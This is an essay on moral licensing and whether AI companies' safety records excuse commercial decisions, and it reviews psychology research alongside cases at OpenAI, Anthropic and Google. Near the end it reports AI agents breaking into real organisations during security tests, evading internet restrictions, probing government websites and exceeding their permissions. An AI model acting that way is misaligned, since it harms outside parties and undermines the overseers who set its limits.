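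A chief executive who felt licensed to misbehave would still need other people's cooperation. Bouzzine and Lueg suggest that leaders can pressure employees into joining in misconduct, and that the misconduct becomes normal practice if leaders repeatedly overrule internal controls. Precise rules and regular reminders of leaders' duties might interrupt this process. The suggestion is plausible, but Bouzzine and Lueg acknowledge that only a few studies have tested the connection between a company's good deeds, licensing and misconduct.

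### Misconduct against the employer and misconduct for it

Suppose two engineers at an AI company each record a safety test as complete without running it. One does it to go home early, which cheats the employer. The other does it to help the company launch its model before a competitor does. Researchers call the second kind of misconduct, which is meant to benefit the employer, unethical pro-organisational behaviour.

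The two experiments on Mechanical Turk covered only cheating against the employer. A commercially driven choice, if it is misconduct at all, is usually misconduct on the employer's behalf, and the same feelings can affect the two types differently. Three studies in China and the United States found that people with more collectivist values, who put the group's interests first, were less willing to act unethically for their own benefit but more willing to do so for their organisation's. Commitment to the organisation's goals helped explain both results. Staff who believe in an AI company's mission may therefore be unusually honest about their working hours and still be willing to bend a safety rule for the company.

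List and Momeni's model can be adapted to the second engineer. In their equation, goodwill discourages cheating because cheating hurts the employer. If the act helps the employer, goodwill becomes a reason to do it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, the engineer expects a personal benefit worth 2 from the launch and feels goodwill worth 4, while guilt counts for 7 against faking the test. The benefit and goodwill total 6, which is less than the guilt, so the engineer refuses. If the company's good record then raises goodwill to 5 and lowers guilt to 5, the total of 7 exceeds the guilt and the engineer fakes the test. Both effects encourage misconduct here, whereas they opposed each other in the transcription job.

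That conclusion depends on the good record lowering guilt. A company's reputation for safety could instead make faking a safety test feel worse, because it would betray what the company stands for. If guilt rose to 9, the engineer would still refuse despite the extra goodwill.

*Cleansing or licensing?* (2024) offers some evidence for this second possibility. It reports a laboratory study, an online experiment and two field studies of how employees feel after acting unethically for their employer. They tend to feel that they owe something morally, which encourages them to make up for the act, but also that they are entitled to something in return for helping the company, which encourages further misconduct. Employees who thought their employer was socially responsible felt more morally obligated and less entitled, and they then helped others more and misbehaved less.

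For the second engineer, this means that working for a company with a good record might make the faked test harder to forget and another one less likely. The research doesn't show whether the record made the first faked test easier, because it covers only what happens after misconduct. The research on executives includes more acts that benefit the company, such as polluting and using a cheaper supplier. But its archival results can't separate licensing from growth, press attention or luck, and its experimental findings are inconsistent.

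An experiment inside a company could test the AI case more directly. Researchers could remind a random half of the staff of their employer's safety record, then ask everyone whether to approve a launch with one promised test unfinished. They would also need to vary whether delaying the launch would hurt the company or only inconvenience the person deciding. By the formula for statistical power, detecting an effect of about 0.15 would take about 700 people in each of the four groups, or 2,800 in total. Showing that licensing differs between the two kinds of misconduct would take considerably more.

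## How a good reputation changes what others excuse

In observer licensing, people excuse an act because of the actor's good record, although they would condemn the same act by someone without one. An executive considering skipping a promised safety test may worry less about her conscience than about what customers, recruits and regulators would say. If she expects them to forgive her because of the company's good record, she can skip the test without feeling any more moral than before.

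A good record can also make people judge misconduct more harshly. A priest who steals from the collection box usually shocks people more than a burglar who does the same.

### Forgiving people with a good record

Effron and Monin described people who had done something good and then something questionable, and asked participants to judge them. In a pilot study, participants were more forgiving when they knew about the good deeds. Two more experiments tested which good deeds excuse which acts.

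When the later act was blatantly wrong, participants were more lenient only if the person's earlier good deeds were unrelated to it. They were more willing to excuse sexual harassment by someone who had fought teenage drug use, but not by someone who had fought sexual harassment, because the act then looked hypocritical. When it was unclear whether the behaviour was harassment, both good deeds made participants more lenient, apparently for different reasons. A record of fighting harassment changed how they interpreted the behaviour, as the credentials account predicts. A record of fighting drug use didn't change their interpretation, so they seem to have forgiven the behaviour anyway, which is closer to the credits account.

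Suppose a company known for careful testing pays its contractors months late. Effron and Monin's results imply that outsiders would forgive it more readily than they would an unknown company, because late payment has nothing to do with testing. Outsiders should also be more forgiving if the company ends a test early and experts disagree about whether the rest of the test mattered. But if the company records a test as complete without running it, its reputation for testing should not make them more lenient.

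Effron and Monin's participants were judging strangers and had nothing to lose by forgiving them. Other licensing results have replicated poorly, so the finer distinctions between types of act need to be repeated in a large preregistered experiment before anyone relies on them.

### Good deeds as insurance

Business researchers have a similar idea, which Godfrey (2005) sums up as "good deeds earn chits" in *The Relationship Between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*. He argues that corporate giving builds goodwill among the people a firm affects, and that this goodwill works like insurance. When something goes wrong, people who think well of the firm are slower to assume bad intentions, so they punish it less.

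Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The relationship between corporate social responsibility and shareholder value*, tested whether corporate social responsibility (CSR) protected firms' share prices during 178 legal and regulatory actions between 1993 and 2003. Their event study compared each share price's movement around the announcement with its expected movement. CSR aimed at society at large gave firms some protection, but CSR aimed at trading partners gave none, perhaps because treating customers and suppliers well looks like ordinary good business. An AI company's safety work falls somewhere between the two, since it is meant to protect the public but customers also want reliable models.

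Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may have expected responsible firms to have better lawyers or more cash. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) examines the penalties themselves, using cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. The Act prohibits US companies from bribing foreign officials, and prosecutors settle almost every case by negotiation. The paper compares sanctions in 131 cases from 1989 to 2016, adjusting for how much revenue the bribes had brought in. Each extra point on a firm's social responsibility score was associated with a sanction about 30% lower, or $6.6 million less. A firm can gain a point by improving on one of about 60 indicators, such as charitable giving.

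Responsible firms might have paid less serious bribes. To rule this out, Hong and colleagues used the length of the legal code in each firm's home state, adjusted for population. Firms in states with more laws tend to have higher scores, but those laws have no obvious effect on what a subsidiary does in China or Iraq, where the most cases arose. When they used only the part of a firm's score that state law predicted, the estimated reduction rose to 65%, or $14.3 million.

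The larger figure is hard to believe. Effects multiply in a logarithmic model, so if one point cut a sanction by 65%, two points would cut it by about 88%. Firms in states with more laws may also have stronger legal departments that negotiate better settlements, whatever prosecutors think of the company. Hong and colleagues found little sign that these firms paid smaller bribes or reported themselves more often, but those checks can't rule out better lawyers. The evidence that these firms received some leniency is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they received.

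A prosecutor may be lenient with an admired company without forgiving what it did, because she expects its reputation to sway the jury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conviction would bring a $20 million penalty. If the prosecutor thinks the chance of conviction is 80%, she expects $16 million from a trial. If she thinks the jurors' admiration for the company lowers that chance to 60%, she expects only $12 million and will settle for less, even if she doesn't admire the company herself. Hong and colleagues cite research by Cohen and Gurun, which found that companies facing jury trials target their advertising and social activities at the area where the jurors are likely to live. Those companies presumably think that a good image helps in court.

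### When good deeds backfire

In 2014, Newman and Cain reported that people can think less of someone who does good for selfish reasons than of someone who is merely selfish, an effect they called tainted altruism. In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) registered their predictions and methods before repeating two of those experiments with 501 Americans who resembled the national population in age, sex and ethnicity.

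Participants read about Frank Mulberry, a department store owner who spent several million dollars to improve his company's reputation and bring in more shoppers. In one version he gave the money to a children's hospital, and in another he spent it on advertising. Two more versions added a reminder of what he could have done instead. Participants rated how ethical he was, how much they approved of what he did and how much they liked him on scales from 1 to 9, and Alcala and colleagues averaged these ratings.

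| What Mulberry did | Average of ethics, approval and liking | Acted as altruistically as he could have |
|---|---|---|
| Donated | 5.28 | 3.98 |
| Advertised | 6.76 | 4.96 |
| Donated, with a reminder that he could have advertised | 6.56 | 5.28 |
| Advertised, with a reminder that he could have donated | 5.58 | 3.34 |

Participants who got no reminder rated Mulberry 1.48 points lower for helping a children's hospital than for buying advertising. The effect size was 0.84, more than five times the licensing effect in Many Labs 3. Participants who were reminded preferred the donor, with an effect size of about 0.55. Newman and Cain had suspected that people judge a donor against someone who gives unselfishly, and that a reminder makes them compare him with someone who gives nothing.

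Participants also considered Mulberry more deceptive when he donated (5.06) than when he advertised (3.36). Alcala and colleagues suggest that people find it sneaky to profit from charity. In the other experiment, participants imagined running either a charity or a corporation and had to choose a promoter to raise money for it. One promoter, Daniel P., kept a share of what he raised. Compared with participants in the corporation version, those in the charity version considered him less moral but just as useful, and gave up more money to avoid hiring him.

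This is stronger evidence than most licensing research, since a large preregistered replication reproduced both the effect and its reversal. But Mulberry didn't break a promise, so the result applies best to how people judge a safety-minded company's ordinary business. A company that says its safety research helps it sell models might get less credit than a competitor that only claims to sell good models. The familiar defence that a less careful company would otherwise lead the field could work like the reminder in the experiment, because it leads people to compare the company with that competitor instead of with an ideal.

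Research on hypocrisy deals more directly with broken promises. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. Someone who condemns a wrong seems to imply that they don't do it, and participants found this more convincing than a direct claim to behave well. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants thought worse of a character who illegally downloaded music after condemning it than of one who had falsely denied doing it. But they judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned something and admitted that they sometimes did it, no more harshly than people who did it and said nothing. Admitting to an unrelated wrong didn't make participants judge hypocrites less harshly.

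An AI company might therefore avoid much of the penalty for hypocrisy by admitting that it sometimes falls short of its standards. But the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes research by Huppert, Herzog and colleagues in which people who admitted to a nuanced moral position were judged more harshly than hypocrites. If audiences treat companies the same way, a company would lose trust immediately by saying it will "usually" finish its safety tests, but if it said "always", it would lose trust only if someone caught it breaking the promise. That would encourage companies to promise more than they can deliver.

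Journalists seem to penalise inconsistency in real firms too. *CEO hypocrisy*, an early manuscript, analyses press coverage of 2,882 chief executives of US companies from 1992 to 2007. It treats executives as overpaid if they earned more than their firm's size, performance and other factors would predict. Overpaid executives were more likely to get negative coverage if their firms gave generously to charity. The manuscript attributes this to hypocrisy, since charity and pay both raise the question of who deserves how much. It also reports some evidence that a good record in other areas, such as diversity or the environment, softened the criticism.

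Vergne, Wernicke and Brenner (2018) report the penalty for philanthropic firms in the published version, *Signal Incongruence and Its Consequences*, and add that these firms were more likely to reduce the excess pay afterwards. One of the three writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *When Doing Good Garners Bad Press* that mixed signals are more likely to bring a firm harsh coverage than a halo effect. Fame could explain part of the result, because well-known firms may give more to charity and attract more journalists. Investors may also punish firms that look hypocritical. *Reputation and corporate social responsibility aberrations, trends, and hypocrisy* (Janney and Gove, 2011) studied investors' reactions in a scandal over backdated stock options.

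### Which reaction to expect

A company with a good reputation can expect leniency when its lapse is ambiguous or has little to do with what it is known for. But when the lapse plainly contradicts that reputation, the company should expect harsher treatment than an unknown one would get, especially if it has criticised others for the same thing.

People may disagree about whether two acts belong to the same domain. *CEO hypocrisy* puts charity in the same domain as executive pay, but predicts that generous treatment of employees will excuse high pay, because it suggests that the firm rewards everyone well. A critic could as easily argue that a firm looks hypocritical if it claims to treat its workers fairly but overpays its CEO.

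"Safety" can also be understood broadly or narrowly. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that Anthropic's safety policy has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current chatbots. Someone who shares her broad view of safety will think that a fraud committed with Claude contradicts Anthropic's reputation. Someone who considers fraud and catastrophe separate subjects might excuse the fraud because of the company's work on catastrophes.

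Khlaaf also says that Anthropic has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She interpreted a change in its policy as a sign that the veneer no longer served Anthropic's interests, so the company was dropping it and wanted to show that it was "open for business".

Other critics, from within the AI safety community, argue more directly that the image protects AI companies from scrutiny. They say the companies recruit policy staff from safety non-profits, and that these recruits' proposals meet less suspicion than those of lobbyists in other industries. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected the image to increase criticism in at least one case. He acknowledged that seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar would bring accusations of hypocrisy, because he had written that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI. These are all opinions, and none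 is based on a comparison of Anthropic with a similar company that lacks its reputation.

### How four audiences might judge an AI company

Recruits who choose a company for its mission have the most reason to feel betrayed if it plainly breaks a commitment, but they also have a reason to interpret its conduct generously, because they want to believe they chose well. One member of the AI safety community recalls asking several Anthropic employees about investors' impression that the company had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Some answered that this had never been an explicit commitment. The group agreed that it was odd and moved on, and the questioner later regretted letting it drop. The employees may have been excusing an ambiguous act because of the company's record, but employees of any company might have defended their employer.

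Safety researchers should be harder to reassure with a vague explanation, because they can judge whether a skipped test mattered. Knowing the people involved could still make them more trusting. A researcher who has worked with a company's safety team may assume that it had good reasons it couldn't publish, but would be less likely to assume this if she knew nobody there. A clear breach should remove this extra trust, and these researchers would probably be among the first to recognise one.

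Customers who keep buying from a company haven't necessarily forgiven it. Bhattacharjee, Berman and Reed (2011) distinguish moral rationalisation, in which people persuade themselves that an act wasn't so bad, from moral decoupling, in which they condemn the act but treat it as irrelevant to performance. They found that decoupling was easier to justify and felt less wrong than rationalisation. A programmer might disapprove of how a company released its latest model and still pay for it because it writes good code. Steady sales after a broken commitment are therefore weak evidence of observer licensing, since customers may have kept buying for reasons unrelated to the company's record.

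Regulators, like the prosecutors in the bribery cases, can give a company with a good reputation the benefit of the doubt. Critics also argue that published safety frameworks reduce pressure for new laws by giving politicians the impression that companies are already dealing with the risks. But a framework also gives regulators specific promises to check. The same critics observed that Meta seemed to suffer little for having no framework at the time. That would fit the research on tainted altruism, in which people applied a lower standard to someone who didn't claim to be doing good.

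### Forgiveness from others and comfort with oneself

Merritt and colleagues ask whether people rely on their good deeds to reassure others or to reassure themselves. For a company's leaders, reassuring others could be enough to produce licensing. Minor and Morgan, in *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, treat damage to a reputation as a business risk like any other, which firms can insure against. Insured people sometimes take less care because they will not bear the full loss, which economists call moral hazard. A company that expects forgiveness has a similar reason to be careless.

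Suppose, again with invented numbers, that skipping a promised test would earn a company $50 million, and that an ordinary company would lose $60 million in contracts and staff when people found out. An executive who thinks only about money would run the test. If she believes her company's reputation would reduce the loss to $40 million, she skips it, even though she feels no more moral than before and thinks the act just as wrong. If she expects a charge of hypocrisy to raise the loss to $80 million, she runs the test, again only because of the money.

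A leader's decision depends on what she expects people to excuse, and she may be wrong. The philanthropic firms that cut their chief executives' pay after bad press may have expected more goodwill than they received. A leader who hears mainly from admirers could make the same mistake and feel free to do something that outsiders will not forgive.

Rotella and colleagues found that licensing was strongest when others were watching, which suggests that expected forgiveness may matter more than self-image. The two explanations call for different remedies. Outsiders can withhold forgiveness, for example by having reviewers assess a decision without knowing which company made it. That would deter an executive who was counting on her company's reputation, but would do less to restrain one who felt she had earned some leeway.

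## Commercial decisions at AI companies that followed safety commitments

Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each made decisions that served their business and weakened or strained an earlier safety commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic have also risked revenue or market position for safety. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so counting them would not show how the companies usually behave.

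### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, meaning ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the problem in four years and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Every AI company wants more of it, so the promise would have been expensive to keep.

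In May 2024, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that OpenAI had not kept this promise. About six people familiar with the team promised this computing power told him that its computing budget never came close to 20%. The team received a much smaller share of the company's quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity between budgets. One source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish research on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one.

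According to the same source, OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The source's three readings of the promise would give the team very different amounts of computing power.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1% a year at first, and the rest at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

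The team lasted about ten months. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given it a single unit in that time and still been on schedule. The words "to date" also fixed the amount, even as OpenAI acquired more chips. If OpenAI's capacity had grown to 300 units a year, even 20 units would have been less than 7% of it.

The promise was also loose about which teams' work counted. OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams besides the new one to contribute, so it could have counted relevant work elsewhere in the company. Kahn's sources knew what the superalignment team received, which is strong evidence about the team but weaker evidence about whether OpenAI kept its promise. OpenAI could have made this argument when Kahn asked for comment, but it did not reply.

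His sources also disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said the team's access to chips worsened after November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the team's two leaders, had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. Sources described him as the only person on the team with enough influence to get it more compute. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start.

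Chips that the team didn't get were available for other uses, but Kahn did not trace where they went. The other leader, Jan Leike, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### The 2024 departures

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company. It confirmed to the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that it was spreading them across its research. Leike asked the colleagues he was leaving to change the company's culture and to act "with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" (Goldman, 2024).

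Other safety researchers left around the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman, who went to Anthropic. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that half of the company's AI safety staff had left within several months. That is a former employee's estimate, and researchers also change jobs for money or to work with friends.

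The employees chose to leave, so their departures were not commercial decisions by OpenAI, but they do show that some of the people best placed to judge the company's safety work had lost confidence in it. Their colleagues' silence is much weaker evidence of confidence, because departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned if they broke it. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

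Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint statement, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces. They began with OpenAI's past good work, writing that the company had raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence. Business Insider quotes them as adding that OpenAI had called for international governance "before such calls were popular" and had helped found the science of testing AI systems for catastrophic risks.

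OpenAI's leaders then defended a shift toward rigorous testing of the models the company was building and away from theories about how to make much more powerful ones safe. This is reasonable, since researchers can learn things from testing a real model that they can't learn from theory. Altman also conceded that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. This is the clearest case of OpenAI's leaders citing their safety record under criticism, but they did so after the team had gone without its chips and been disbanded.

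### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control in 2019. In 2024, it proposed to end that control. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review that October. Under Delaware law, she represents the people a non-profit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its non-profit would stay in charge. Board chair Bret Taylor said OpenAI decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the officials more credit, attributing the change to their "engagement and prompting".

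Altman explained the rest of the plan in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that the company couldn't supply as much AI as people wanted, and that meeting the demand would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, which he said made sense when one company looked likely to dominate the field but not when there were many strong competitors. The company would now issue ordinary shares.

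Altman also wrote about safety in the letter. He said OpenAI was "proud of our track record", and listed its launches, its alignment research and its practice of having people attack its models to find weaknesses. He presented this as part of delivering beneficial AI. He argued that OpenAI needed the new structure to raise the capital its mission required, and did not argue that its record entitled it to the change. OpenAI gave the same financial reason in a later statement.

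OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal removed a restriction on raising capital that dated from OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion and kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. It gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It will get more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

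Taylor (2025) argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that the OpenAI Foundation will have more to spend on good causes as the company succeeds. The Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, which had an implied value of about $500 billion, so each further $100 billion would add $26 billion to its holding. The Foundation plans to begin by spending $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI. This gives OpenAI's leaders a charitable reason for almost any decision that makes the company more valuable. Taylor also claimed that OpenAI had "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

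Jennings obtained several conditions that support part of that claim. On safety and security, the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the for-profit's board, although he can attend its meetings and see its papers.

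The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit overlap heavily. The Foundation started with eight directors, and all except Kolter also joined the for-profit's board. OpenAI promised that one of those seven would leave the for-profit's board within a year. The shared directors must therefore weigh profit in some discussions and disregard it in others.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records OpenAI's agreement with that state. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign against the original plan, counts 20 concessions across the two states. The campaign still considers the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but much better than the first proposal. OpenAI gained access to capital and accepted some safety rules that it can't change as freely as its own policies, during a review by officials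 who could have challenged the deal in court.

### Anthropic's assurances about the frontier

Anthropic's founders argued that safety researchers needed access to frontier models, the most capable at a given time, because some dangers might appear only in very capable systems and some safety methods work only on large ones. The company acknowledged that such access could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology and said it would try hard to avoid that.

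Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. It released Claude to the public later, once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. A company interested only in sales would probably have launched sooner.

Anthropic's leaders reportedly went further in private. At least two early investors came away believing that the company had committed not to push the frontier. Someone else who discussed the subject with Dario Amodei in October 2022 understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only its second-best, and would wait for a competitor to move first. The first two public versions of Claude were consistent with this account, since Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

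In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and described it as advancing the frontier. Its later releases have regularly done the same. The employees quoted earlier about this dispute believed that holding back had once been a priority but never an explicit commitment.

The evidence for a promise is mainly people's memories of private conversations, in which a statement of current plans can easily sound like a commitment. But several people independently formed the same impression, so a single listener's mistake can't explain it. Anthropic's published argument for working at the frontier, which is based on its safety mission, explains why the company would build frontier models but not why it would sell them before its competitors had anything as good. Selling them brought in customers and revenue, and left some early supporters feeling that Amodei had gone back on his word.

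### Gulf investment and Google's weapons pledge

In a 2025 memo to employees, Amodei explained why Anthropic would seek Gulf investment despite his view that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI. He argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without the region's money.

His defence was that an investor's money is separate from its influence. He recognised that the two are hard to keep apart, because a fund that might invest again in the next round has what he called "soft power" over the company. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without granting any conditions, which he thought was probably still many billions of dollars, and refusing if the investors asked for conditions. In the published passages of the memo, he justified taking the money by this distinction and by competition, and did not cite Anthropic's safety record.

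In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone programme, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025. Google's leaders said that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should be ahead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security.

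Google announced its new AI principles alongside its annual report on responsible AI, which described the company's good work, but it explained the change in terms of geopolitics. The new principles left Google free to compete for military work that the old ones had ruled out, although this does not show that the company has built a weapon.

Google and Anthropic both appealed to democracy. Google cited it as a reason to relax a restriction, while for Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, the same principle made the investment awkward.

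### Anthropic's policy on pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 based the precautions the company had to take on what its models could do. If tests showed, for example, that a model could help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. If its precautions fell behind, the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

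Anthropic loosened some details of its safety commitments before it changed the central promise. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the deadline to six months, saying that rushed tests would be worse. In May 2025, the same month it first put its security standard into practice, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It called the revision minor.

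On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which drops the earlier promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the new version as the most significant update so far. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its progress towards them, but says these are not "hard commitments" (Anthropic, 2026).

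Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests had not produced clear answers. A model could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge without anyone being able to establish that it was dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that newer models had overtaken the ones they studied. Second, the US government had become more interested in competition and growth than in safety rules. Third, a single company might be unable to take some of the precautions for more advanced models. The research organisation RAND found that the highest level of security for a model, which would protect it against the most capable state attackers, wasn't currently achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

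Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher precautions loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose. Changing the policy openly was probably more honest. But Anthropic gave up the promise before it reached the levels at which it expected the rules to become hardest to follow.

In a long account of its safety record, Anthropic credited its old policy with pushing it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. It also saw the policy's influence in new laws in California, New York and the European Union. In the same assessment, it admitted that the policy had not achieved other things it had hoped for. Anthropic kept the parts it considered successful and gave the failures as its reason for dropping the rest.

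An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, also defended the company by pointing out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to change it. The policy had warned that the company might remove important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the employee accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. The warning makes the revision less of a breach, but it also means the original promise was weaker than it sounded.

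Some later revisions gave outsiders more power. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate. Any company has that freedom, and the earlier promise was valuable because it limited Anthropic's discretion.

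### Decisions that put safety ahead of sales

In early 2026, the US defence department wanted Anthropic to lift safeguards on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, even though this put a contract at risk. It argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The refusal may have helped Anthropic with employees and customers who share its concerns, but the company risked losing a powerful customer to competitors.

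Anthropic also stopped some of its own work that summer. At the end of July, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In a post on August 31, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause came about six months after Anthropic had dropped the rule requiring one. Anthropic did not say how much the lost time cost.

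OpenAI paused some of its training after a similar incident in July, when its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It later explained in *Path to Astra* that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

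In September, OpenAI paused training, testing and most other use of its most capable models with outside tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had evaded internet restrictions on September 20 and questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

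OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters on September 28. The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at the time, so a delay could have been expensive.

OpenAI and Anthropic cited incidents, not a good record, as the reason for these pauses. The incidents also gave them ordinary business reasons to stop. A model that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its maker to lawsuits, and few customers want an agent that exceeds its permissions. Anthropic's refusal of the defence department differs in this respect, because the customer was asking for fewer restrictions.

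### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have weaker safety credentials and ranked below the three leaders in the AI Safety Index. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns, though he also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. If safety was the reason for the delay, companies with strong credentials are not the only ones that make sacrifices for safety. But the account is Zuckerberg's own, and a company can have other reasons to delay a model, such as disappointing performance.

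xAI released its Grok 4.6 model on August 12, in the same month as OpenAI's first pause. In September, Musk endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to moderate its pace. The release is poor evidence that xAI takes less care, because OpenAI had stopped in response to an attack by its own agents. Neither company offers a close match for Anthropic's change of policy or OpenAI's computing pledge, since a company has to make a demanding promise before it can weaken one.

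### The cases compared

| Decision | Earlier credential | Reason the company gave | Did it cite its safety record? | Gain or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives its superalignment team far less compute than expected, 2023–24 | Promise of 20% of the compute it had in July 2023 | None for the shortfall | Yes, but only later, in reply to Leike | More chips for other work; loss of senior safety researchers |
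| OpenAI restructures, 2025 | Founding mission and non-profit control | Need for capital | Yes, as a secondary point | Easier fundraising; 20 concessions to two states |
| Anthropic releases frontier models, from 2024 | Reported private assurances | Safety research needs frontier models | It cited its mission | Customers and revenue; some early supporters lost trust |
| Anthropic seeks Gulf investment, 2025 | Amodei's statements about democracy | Staying at the frontier | Not in the published passages | Possibly billions of dollars; charges of hypocrisy |
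| Google removes its weapons pledge, 2025 | AI principles of 2018 | Democracies should lead in AI | It published a report on responsible AI alongside | Freedom to seek more military work |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Unclear tests, little government action, precautions beyond one company's reach | Yes, at length, along with failures | Freedom to continue training; a weaker public commitment |
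| Anthropic refuses the defence department, 2026 | Limits on the use of Claude | Surveillance and unreliable autonomous weapons | It relied on the limits themselves | Contract at risk |
| Anthropic pauses some training, summer 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer required a pause | Better security and alignment after incidents | No, it cited problems | Several weeks of some training |
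| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Preparedness Framework | Additional safeguards after incidents | No, it cited problems | Lost training time |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Preparedness Framework | Model exceeded its permissions in tests, according to press reports | No, as far as reported | Loss of an October launch |
| Meta delays Muse, 2026 | Weaker reputation for safety | Safety and security concerns | Zuckerberg cited the delay itself as evidence of care | Later launch |

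## The argument that safety credentials license commercial choices, premise by premise

The argument that safety credentials made AI companies' commercial choices easier rests on four premises:

1. Leaders and staff take their company's safety record as evidence that they themselves are good.
2. This makes them more comfortable with a later doubtful choice, not less.
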